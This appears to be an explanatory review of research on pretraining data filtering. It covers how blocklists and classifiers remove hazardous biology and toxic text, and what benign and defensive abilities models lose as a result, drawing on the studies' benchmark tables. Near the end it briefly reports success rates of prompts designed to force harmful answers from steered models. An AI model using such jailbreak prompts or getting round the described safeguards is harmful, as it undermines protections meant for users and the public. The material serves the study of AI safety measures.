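# What Pretraining Filters Cost: The Loss of Benign and Defensive Abilities in Language Models

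## How text is filtered before training, and how the cost is measured

Pretraining data filtering removes selected text from the data on which developers first train a language model. Developers use it to keep the model from learning something harmful, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, or from picking up abusive language. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) lists basic filtering among the safety measures of most leading developers. Filtering is appealing partly because once a model has an ability, later training tends to hide it rather than remove it, and a determined user can often recover the ability. But filtering can also weaken abilities that developers want to keep. Removing text about dangerous viruses also removes information about virology, and removing insults takes away examples that could help a model recognize them. Any unintended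 fall in ability is a collateral loss. Researchers disagree about how large these losses are and which abilities they affect.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) from the tokens before it in a very large body of text, the corpus. It learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on removing hazardous biology, used a corpus of about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. That is too much for people to read, so a program has to decide what to remove.

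### Kinds of filter

The crudest filter is a blocklist, which drops any document containing a forbidden word. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) recounts that C4, a widely used web corpus, was filtered this way with a public list of obscene terms. Different lists can match very different text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran two lists over web sentences that mention named people. One matched mostly sexual vocabulary, while the other, a hate-speech list, had both "slave" and "married to" among its five most frequent matches.

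A trained classifier is a smaller model that has learned from labelled examples to score documents. The developer picks a threshold and removes everything that scores above it, so lowering the threshold removes more. Longpre and colleagues scored C4 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. A threshold of 0.95 left 98% of the corpus, and a threshold of 0.3 left 61%. Different classifiers also flag different text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's sample, one toxicity classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged.

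O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents with a blocklist and then a classifier. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology, and passed any document with at least two of those terms to the classifier. The blocklist alone would remove 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Adding the classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, reduced the share to 0.94%. Even the most compute-intensive version of this pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training, so the drawback that matters is the loss of ability.

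All of these methods discard whole documents. Rathi and Radford instead filter single tokens, so they can keep an article on hydroponics and filter out only its passing mention of *E. coli*. Loss masking leaves the flagged token in place as context for later tokens but does not train the model to predict it. Removal replaces the token with a placeholder, which hides the word completely but makes the surrounding text less coherent. The classifier needs the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related field to preserve. They report that, for the same damage to medicine, token filtering damages biology less than whole-document filtering does.

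Developers say little about which of these methods they use. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found eight kinds of strategy, including lists of banned websites and hand-picked sources. They also list ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mention no strategy. Most of what outsiders know about the abilities lost to filtering therefore comes from models built for research.

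### Precision and recall

Recall and precision measure how well a filter sorts documents. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful. A filter can do well on one and badly on the other, and when harmful text is rare, precision is harder to keep high than recall.

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 1% are harmful. A filter catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

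| | In the corpus | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 49,500 | 940,500 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 58,500 | 941,500 |

The filter's recall is 90%, but only 9,000 of the 58,500 documents it flags are harmful, a precision of about 15%. Roughly 85% of the documents it removes are therefore harmless. To reduce that share to 50%, the filter would have to flag fewer than one in a hundred harmless documents.

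A filter's mistakes are not spread evenly across the harmless text. A filter for hazardous biology will often flag a paper on vaccines but rarely a recipe. Suppose that 100,000 of the harmless documents in the example are ordinary biology and that all the errors fall there. Losing 5% of the harmless text then means losing half of the ordinary biology, even though the whole corpus shrinks by less than 6%.

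Real filters show the same pattern. The blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98% and a precision between 44% and 58%, depending on the test collection. Hazardous papers made up over a third of the documents in the harder collection, a far higher share than on the open web, so precision in use was probably lower. If the classifier's labels at a threshold of 0.5 are roughly right, only about one in nine documents the blocklist flagged was hazardous. With the classifier set to a very low threshold, the two-stage filter still wrongly removed an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19 and a news item on oil prices. It also removed an entry on combining antibiotics, though whether that was an error depends on how broadly one defines hazardous content.

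A classifier can score well on labelled examples and still filter training data poorly. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of spotting text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When they added it as a second check after a classifier that needs less compute, the resulting model did slightly better on weapons-related questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages.

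### Comparing models with and without the text

The direct way to measure the abilities lost to filtering is a matched comparison, in which two models are trained alike, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus, and both are tested. If nothing else differs between the models, the filter explains any gap in their results, but in practice something else usually does differ.

Filtering shrinks the corpus, which makes the effect of the filter itself harder to measure. Longpre and colleagues found that stricter toxicity filters lowered scores on question-answering tasks unrelated to toxicity, but acknowledged that the smaller corpus might be the reason. Later studies hold the amount of training constant. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that both models had the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues repeated part of the filtered corpus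 until the token counts matched. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, gave every model the same number of training steps. Their models learn from protein sequences instead of prose, and the filter removed viral proteins.

Replacing filtered text makes the filter's effect harder to measure, because the new text also affects the model. In one version of their filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents discarded from the last stage of training with others that contained blocklisted terms but had passed the classifier. This kept the proportion of science steady, which is sensible for a developer, but it means the comparison measures the filter and the replacement together. That model scored 54% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, against 47% for the unfiltered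 one. Removing virology papers seems very unlikely to have caused this gain, which may be due to the replacement text or to chance.

Pretraining is expensive, so most studies train each version of a model only once, and chance can affect their results. Longpre and colleagues and Maiwald and colleagues both list the single run as a limitation. Two runs on the same corpus produce slightly different models because the parameters start at random values and the documents are shuffled. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing only the starting values or only the document order produced nearly as much variation between runs as changing both.

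Averages across many tests stay fairly steady from run to run, but results on single tests vary more. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three repeats of the baseline gave averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but the method's apparent effect on one grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated only the last tenth of training, three times. The average barely moved, while scores on one science test ranged from 73.8 to 75.1. Full repeats would probably have varied more. The largest check of this kind, *PolyPythias* (2025), used ten runs at each of five model sizes and found training largely stable, with some exceptions.

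So a one-point fall on a single subject, from one pair of models, is weak evidence. Error bars do not always help, because many reflect only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts the variation between runs of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text) at about twice the error from the choice of questions. The same caution applies to Maiwald and colleagues' finding that the filter left performance on non-viral proteins unchanged within a narrow margin, because their test covers 3,000 proteins but only one training run per model.

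### Units of loss

The most sensitive measure is text-prediction loss. For each token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The average loss over a body of text measures how well the model predicts that kind of text, and lower is better. Rathi and Radford, for instance, compare the loss on medical papers with the loss on biology papers and on papers from unrelated fields. Some studies instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. Rathi and Radford also asked their largest models questions, because neither number directly measures what a user would notice and because loss masking acts on the same quantity that the loss measures.

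Most of those questions are multiple-choice, and there the raw percentage misleads. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. Chen and colleagues therefore use a relative score:

relative score = (accuracy with filter − chance) ÷ (accuracy without filter − chance)

A relative score of 1 means no change, and 0 means that the filtered model is guessing. The target capability, which the filter is meant to reduce, was measured with WMDP, a public test of knowledge that serves as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Accuracy fell 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model went from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8. The relative score is therefore 5.8 ÷ 8.7, or 0.67, which is reported as a 33% reduction. The same 2.9-point drop in a model that scored 80% would be a reduction of about 5%.

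When accuracy is close to chance, a small uncertainty in it creates a large uncertainty in the estimated reduction. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction could be anything from 25% to 41%. The chance baseline can also be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

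The relative score should also be used for harmless abilities, because small drops in percentage points are easy to dismiss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university knowledge in 57 subjects, accuracy was 44.9% without filtering and 43.2% with O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter. That is a loss of about 9% of the unfiltered model's score above chance. The comparison uses only one pair of models, so the difference may be partly noise.

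### Three kinds of cost

The damage a study finds depends on which abilities it tests. *Neighbouring capability* is harmless ability that draws on text similar to what the filter removes. Chen and colleagues tested this with chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. O'Brien and colleagues reported results for high-school and college biology separately from those for 53 largely unrelated subjects. *Defensive capability* is the ability to recognise, prevent or repair a harm. Longpre and colleagues measured one form of it by fine-tuning each model on labelled examples of offensive language and checking how well it classified new ones. *General capability* covers the rest, such as everyday reasoning, prose and code. Neither Chen and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues tested a defensive ability, so their reports of little or no damage don't rule out a loss of defensive capability.

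Even a perfect filter, one that removed no ordinary biology by mistake, could affect the three losses differently. The loss of neighbouring knowledge would shrink, though some would remain wherever hazardous papers also teach ordinary biology. The loss of defensive ability might not shrink at all, because the model would have learned it from the harmful text itself. General capability would depend mostly on how much text was removed and what replaced it.

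Researchers hold four views on filtering. The first is that accurate filters cause almost no loss of useful abilities. The second is that a model needs examples of harm to recognise it, and the third is that attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. The fourth, and most radical, is that developers should remove all text about people and accept the resulting loss of abilities. The disagreement is about how far useful and harmful abilities come from the same text, whether the usual tests would reveal a loss, how much technical work depends on knowing about people, and whether developers can restore a lost ability later without restoring the hazard.

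## The view that accurate filters cost almost nothing

Supporters of this view start from where a model gets its facts. An explanation of how cells make protein appears in textbooks, encyclopedias, revision notes and forum answers, thousands of times over. A specialised finding about how one virus infects its host may appear in only a few dozen papers. A filter that finds those papers can keep the model from learning the finding and still leave it plenty of text about cells. O'Brien and colleagues state the premise in general terms: scientific and engineering knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small subset of its training documents. (They suspect that attitudes, such as toxicity, work differently.)

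On this argument, even a fairly crude filter might be good enough. Suppose a hazardous fact appears in 20 documents and an ordinary fact in 10,000. A filter with 98% recall leaves, on average, fewer than one of the 20. If the same filter wrongly removes half the documents containing the ordinary fact, 5,000 remain, and the model will very probably still learn the fact. So the filter doesn't need high precision as long as the useful facts are common. The argument is weaker for harmless facts that are rare, such as the result of a single study on hepatitis, because a filter can remove every copy by mistake.

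Supporters also expect the mistakes to become rarer. O'Brien and colleagues call better classification "a tractable engineering problem" rather than an inherent limit of filtering. Their blocklist removed almost a tenth of the training documents, and they were surprised by how little this hurt most test scores. They concluded that developers should usually worry more about filtering too little than about filtering too much.

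### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried six ways of spotting text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needs the least compute measures how densely names from a list of hazardous items appear in a document. Another needs slightly more compute and learns from labelled examples which words and word pairs mark harmful text. They also fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples, and prompted a much larger one, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to flag documents that broke a written set of rules.

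The other two methods compare how well two models predict a document. If a model specialised in weapons text predicts the document much better than an ordinary model, the document probably contains weapons text. One method trains the specialist model further on harmful documents, while the other only puts examples of them in its prompt.

Claude wrote the classifiers' test documents, answering WMDP questions to produce harmful ones and MMLU chemistry and biology questions to produce harmless ones. The prompted Sonnet classifier did best on these, and the small fine-tuned model came close, with an F1 score of 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small model. They also tried adding Sonnet as a second check and the list of names as a parallel check, but neither consistently improved the results, so they used the small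 model alone.

They then ran matched comparisons at several thresholds. The 33% reduction in above-chance accuracy on WMDP came at a threshold of 0.939.

Chen and colleagues tested harmless abilities using prose, code, mathematics, all of MMLU, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which they call natural science. At the chosen threshold, none of the five scores fell significantly. At the other thresholds, filtering did no apparent harm to four of the scores, but the mathematics results were noisy, with filtered models doing worse at some thresholds and better at others.

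The natural science result matters most here. For prose and code, Chen and colleagues measured perplexity and converted it to a relative score:

relative score = 2 − (perplexity with filter ÷ perplexity without filter)

A 1% rise in perplexity gives a score of 0.99. A model could lose a good deal of specialist biology without predicting ordinary prose or code much worse, so a score near 1 on those tests is weak evidence about neighbouring capabilities. Chen and colleagues expected damage in chemistry and biology, and they report that an overly aggressive filter mainly harms those subjects. They claim only that some thresholds reduce the target capability while leaving chemistry and biology intact.

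However, the filter had only a modest effect at the chosen threshold, and the model kept two thirds of its above-chance score on WMDP. A mild filter can do little harm to benign abilities even if a filter strong enough to remove the whole capability would do much more. Chen and colleagues also chose their filter by comparing results on WMDP and natural science, then reported its success on the same tests. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate how good it is. They describe the models only as medium-sized, so it is hard to judge how far the result would carry over to a commercial system.

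### Stronger filters for hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues removed much more of the target capability. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, using identical settings. One full run took about five days on 128 high-end processors, and the contract for all the pretraining runs was $476,000.

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter using two collections of papers that the makers of WMDP had assembled. The first holds 24,453 papers on the biology that WMDP covers, and the second holds 66,360 papers on general biology, which served as examples of text to keep. A term could enter the blocklist only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the first collection. To prepare the classifier for ordinary web text, they had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams, and added about 75,000 web documents that another model had labelled. This may have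 helped them avoid the mismatch that Chen and colleagues suspected in their own test documents.

The first collection includes the papers that the WMDP questions came from. The filter therefore targeted the test's sources, and it would probably work less well on hazards that are less neatly catalogued.

O'Brien and colleagues compared several combinations of filters. The strongest used the blocklist alone, which removed between 8% and 10% of documents from each stage of pretraining. The others sent some or all of the flagged documents to the classifier, which returned many of them to the corpus. The non-profit research group EleutherAI released the baseline model on the page *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, which gives scores for the whole series of models. The table shows five of these models, with scores in per cent. "Classifier" means the blocklist followed by the classifier, with its threshold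 in brackets.

| Main stage | Final stage | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, no options shown | MMLU | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 55.8 | 47.1 |
| Classifier (0.5) | Classifier (0.5) | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 77.0 | 55.3 | 46.9 |
| Classifier (0.0105) | Classifier (0.0105) | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 55.4 | 51.8 |
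| Blocklist | Classifier (0.0105) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 55.8 | 54.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 55.9 | 47.3 |

PIQA tests physical common sense, and HellaSwag requires a model to pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In the second version of WMDP, the prompt leaves out the four options. The researchers check which option the model assigns the highest probability as an answer, so random guessing would still score 25%.

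These scores partly support the premise that hazardous facts sit in a small share of documents. With the classifier at 0.5, the filter removed only about 1% of documents from the main stage and 2% from the final one. The above-chance score on WMDP fell by 61% without answer options and by 28% on multiple choice. The blocklist alone removed about nine times as many documents from the main stage. It reduced the score without options to chance, but lowered the multiple-choice score by only 42%. A large part of what WMDP measures therefore seems to come from about 1% of the corpus. The rest is harder to remove, although some of the remaining multiple-choice score may reflect skill at eliminating wrong options.

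The model that used the blocklist in the main stage and the classifier in the final stage best supports this view. Its above-chance score on WMDP fell by half on multiple-choice questions and by 84% when no answer options were given, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points. The replacement science text in its final stage may have protected some of the harmless knowledge.

Chance variation makes the small differences on MMLU hard to interpret. EleutherAI also released scores for models that had finished only the main stage. The unfiltered model scored 42.8% on MMLU, the model filtered with the classifier at 0.0105 scored 41.0%, and the model filtered with the blocklist scored 43.5%. Ordinary variation between training runs is a more likely explanation for this pattern than the milder filter doing harm and the stronger one helping. The 1.7-point loss under the strongest filter may therefore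 be noise, but a real loss of a point or so could equally show up as a gap of only 0.1 points.

The reported gap varies within the paper. In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues again compare the unfiltered model with the best filtered one, and the difference on MMLU is about one point, 45.7% against 44.7%. The experiment tested whether filtering had removed practice with multiple-choice questions along with the biology. The researchers trained both models further on about 99,000 documents of such questions, after removing any that contained blocklisted terms. Both models gained about two points on WMDP and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points, so the filtered model had evidently lost knowledge rather than skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

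Filtering also compares well with some alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing on the target subject. It lowered the unfiltered model's WMDP multiple-choice score to 29.5%, below the score reached with any filter, but the model also lost 1.3 points on MMLU and 5.3 on HellaSwag. A variant with additional training reduced the HellaSwag loss but increased the MMLU loss. A developer who rejects filtering because of its collateral loss may face a similar loss from another safeguard.

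### The evidence on ordinary biology

O'Brien and colleagues claim in their abstract that they observed no degradation of "unrelated capabilities". Biology is a related capability, so this doesn't rule out the loss that seems most likely. Their separate test of high-school and college biology doesn't settle the question either. It leaves out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP, and they show its results only as bars on a chart, without numbers. They describe the effects on the chart's general tests as minor. EleutherAI's released results combine all the MMLU subjects into one score.

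The combined score can't rule out a substantial loss in biology. High-school and college biology are two of the 57 subjects, so a ten-point drop in both would lower the combined score by only about a third of a point, which is less than the variation between runs.

High-school biology also appears many times in a large corpus. If filtering damages related abilities, the damage should appear first in specialised medicine and biology, where only a few papers may report a given finding. The filter did remove such papers, and most of the documents discarded in the final stage were scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues print a few drawn at random, including a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients, and a summary of research on why the body rejects transplanted lungs. Researchers in these fields would want a model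 to know such work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have a high rate of false positives and may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

### Tasks that neither study included

Neither study tested defensive abilities, so it is unknown whether a filtered model could recognise a dangerous request, help a hospital interpret an outbreak or check a vaccine study for errors. These tasks draw on much of the material that the filters remove.

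Neither team tested free-form biology work, such as planning an experiment or explaining a surprising result. O'Brien and colleagues could not easily have done so with their models. EleutherAI warns that the models don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves because they were only pretrained. Testing practical work would have required training them further without restoring the missing knowledge.

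The models also knew less biology to begin with than other models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full biology part of WMDP. It reached 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a similarly sized model from Meta, scored 72.4%. The models in the study therefore had less specialised biology to lose. In a stronger model, the same filter might remove abilities that these models never had, but a stronger model might also recover more from the text that remains.

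### Filtering at different model sizes

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides some newer evidence on what happens as models grow. It describes GRAM, an alternative to filtering that gives a model a removable group of artificial neurons for each sensitive field. During training, only the virology group learns from virology text, so deleting that group later removes most of what the model learned about virology. The evidence relevant here comes from the ordinary filtered models that the researchers trained for comparison.

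*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* covers models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models and their corpora grew, the gap between retained and removed capabilities widened with both filtering and GRAM. This result favours filtering, because the gap should have narrowed if larger models could work out the missing knowledge from what they had left. In a separate experiment with four sensitive fields (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code), deleting a GRAM module removed the matching capability about as well as filtering did. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports no loss of general performance.

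This does not quite replicate the earlier results at a larger scale, because the largest model is smaller than those of O'Brien and colleagues and the researchers measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks. They also trained on data from the four sensitive fields alongside a general collection of text, code and papers. Finding hazardous passages scattered through a web corpus, where a filter makes most of its mistakes, is harder. The experiment therefore supports the idea that knowledge stays separable as models grow, but it provides little evidence about how much harmless text a real filter would remove.

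### What developers report

At least one large developer has released models trained with this kind of filtering. In the model card for its August 2025 open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), which quotes the card.

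O'Brien and colleagues found mentions of harmful-content filtering in documents from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. None of these companies said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a commercial filter weakened a model's benign or defensive abilities. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and concern over copyright.

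There may also be less favourable results that the public can't fully examine. Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed the work of Chen and colleagues in an online note (O'Brien, 2026) because two teams had reached the same broad conclusion by different methods. But O'Brien added that this agreement was hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI, and called for more open research on pretraining.

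By autumn 2026, O'Brien worried that *Deep Ignorance* had "painted a too rosy picture" of the protection filtering provides, because someone with an open-weight model can still fine-tune it on the missing material or supply that material in the prompt. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then to fail as models become more capable. This doesn't contradict the finding that general test scores held up, but even a small loss of useful biology knowledge isn't worth accepting if the protection soon disappears.

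Anthropic's objection has more to do with legitimate users. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vetted laboratory may need advanced knowledge of virology to develop a vaccine, but perhaps the general public should not have that knowledge. To serve both by filtering, a company would have to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive at the largest sizes. A matched comparison doesn't capture this problem, because researchers count a lower WMDP score as a success even though some of the lost knowledge would have been useful to the laboratory.

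GRAM is meant to avoid this problem by letting a company switch the knowledge on for trusted users, but Anthropic has not used it in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. Anthropic also says that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method, including GRAM and filtering, to separate them cleanly.

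## The view that a model must see harmful language to recognise it

Filters for hazardous biology remove facts that few people need, but toxicity filters remove language that some people need a model to recognise. Moderators, for example, use language models to find hate speech on social media. Critics of toxicity filtering argue that a model can't learn to spot abuse that is almost absent from its pretraining data. Much abuse contains no swear words, and a word that is a slur from a stranger may be a greeting between friends. On this view, a model learns such differences from a large amount of real speech, and a few thousand labelled examples later in training can't make up for what was filtered out.

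A similar argument applies to what the model itself writes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that people often cause offence unintentionally because they don't know all the ways a remark can be toxic. They suspect that a model with a poor grasp of toxicity has the same problem, and that adding toxic text to the corpus would make its output easier to detoxify afterwards.

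### Detection after toxicity filtering

The main evidence on detection comes from Longpre and colleagues, who in 2023 trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered versions of C4. They filtered with the Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and lowered its threshold in steps from 0.95 to 0.3. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

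They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from three collections. Social Bias Frames covers the offensive stereotypes that a remark implies, and Toxigen covers subtle attacks on minority groups. DynaHate consists of several rounds of examples designed to fool classifiers.

The detection scores in the table are the percentage chance that a model rates a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. The last column shows the percentage of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

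| Documents removed | Share of C4 left | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate, round 3 | DynaHate, round 4 | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 49.6 |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 41.8 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 41.9 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | 40.3 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 34.8 |
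| Above 0.5 | 76% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 30.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 19.8 |

Heavier filtering made the models less abusive but also worse at detecting abuse. The inverse filter gave the best detection on all four tests and the most toxic output. The largest losses in detection came at the strictest threshold, mostly on DynaHate. The model lost a quarter of its score above chance on DynaHate's fourth round, compared with about 2% on Toxigen. A heavily filtered model may therefore cope with typical abuse but miss carefully disguised abuse. The loss persisted even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, with 128 labelled examples in each.

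The smaller differences are hard to trust. Longpre and colleagues give a second set of scores for unfiltered C4, as the baseline for a separate set of tests. In that set, the score is 93.1 instead of 91.2 on Social Bias Frames, and 87.4 instead of 89.0 on the third round of DynaHate. At thresholds of 0.5 and above, nearly every score fell, but most of the losses are smaller than the gap between the two baselines. The drop at 0.3 is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but its size varies with the corpus. On the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, code and research papers, the same threshold lowered the score on the fourth round of DynaHate by 2.8 points, compared with 8.6 on C4.

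The smaller corpus may also explain some of the losses, especially in general ability. Average performance on a broad set of question-answering tests fell by 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5, which left 76% of the data, and by 2.7% at 0.3, which left 61%. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes a control that the earlier experiment lacked. The researchers removed all the toxic sentences from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total, and separately removed the same number of non-toxic sentences. General performance fell slightly, and by the same amount, in both cases. At least in these small models, losing text seems to have caused the drop, whether or not the text was toxic.

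A smaller corpus is a poor explanation for why toxicity filtering weakens detection. Longpre and colleagues also tested quality filters, which remove text that looks unlike Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The strictest of these removed more than half of C4, yet detection improved on all four tests, roughly matching the inverse toxicity filter. Documents with high toxicity scores also tended to score well for quality, so the quality filter may have raised the toxic share of the remaining text, which fits the idea that toxic text helps detection. Removing academic papers from the Pile left detection unchanged, while removing books, which made up less of the data but were more toxic, made it worse.

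These are small models by the standards of 2026, and the tests measure detection only after fine-tuning for the task. A current model that classifies posts from written instructions might lose more or less of this ability. In newer work on medicine, Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text but struggled with distinctions within medicine. A model filtered for toxicity might similarly recognise that a post is about race or religion but misjudge whether it is hateful.

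### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li and colleagues trained models of about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abusive posts. They raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models on each mixture. Since the amount of clean text never changed, a shortage of it can't explain the results. However, the models with more 4chan text trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion, which may have helped them a little.

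To measure detection, they showed each model four worked examples and then asked whether statements from Toxigen were toxic. Detection improved steadily as the 4chan share grew, though they show this only on a chart, without exact numbers. General ability, measured by MMLU, barely changed. Models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored between 31.2% and 32.8%, not far above guessing.

Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents many concepts as directions in a space of numbers, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. If toxicity overlaps heavily with something harmless, suppressing it will damage the harmless concept too. They measure the overlap of a concept *i* by its closest neighbour:

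overlap of *i* = the largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*

Here *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. An overlap of 0 means the concept shares its direction with no other concept, and 1 means it shares its direction entirely with another concept.

Li and colleagues first tested this on a toy network that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. Even the best arrangement would leave an average overlap of 0.43, and in practice the common patterns overlapped by about 0.8. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more, but the difference shrank as the researchers added examples of them. By analogy, a model that has seen little abuse may not have a clear, separate concept of it.

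Li and colleagues then looked for such a concept in the language models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, on each of the 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. On average, the probes identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the model with 25% 4chan than in the clean model. This gain is small, but they put more weight on the fact that the 4chan model had more heads with very accurate probes, because their main detoxification method adjusts only the heads whose probes are most accurate.

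This method, called steering, pushes the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model generates text. The table compares it with other ways of detoxifying the clean model and the model trained with 10% 4chan data. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from two sets of prompts, Toxigen (TG) and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP). The loss measures text prediction on ordinary web text.

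| Treatment | Clean: TG | Clean: RTP | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: TG | 10% 4chan: RTP | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
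| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Fine-tuning on preferences | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. The clearest case is preference fine-tuning, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The two models then had nearly the same loss, 2.73 for the 4chan model and 2.71 for the clean one, but the 4chan model's toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts was less than half the clean model's.

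The steering results are less clear, because the same setting damaged the 4chan model more. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, making it much worse at predicting ordinary text. A fairer comparison is between settings that did similar damage, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (a loss of 2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

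Li and colleagues also tried 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. Under strong steering, 46% of them worked on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. With so few prompts, this difference could be due to chance.

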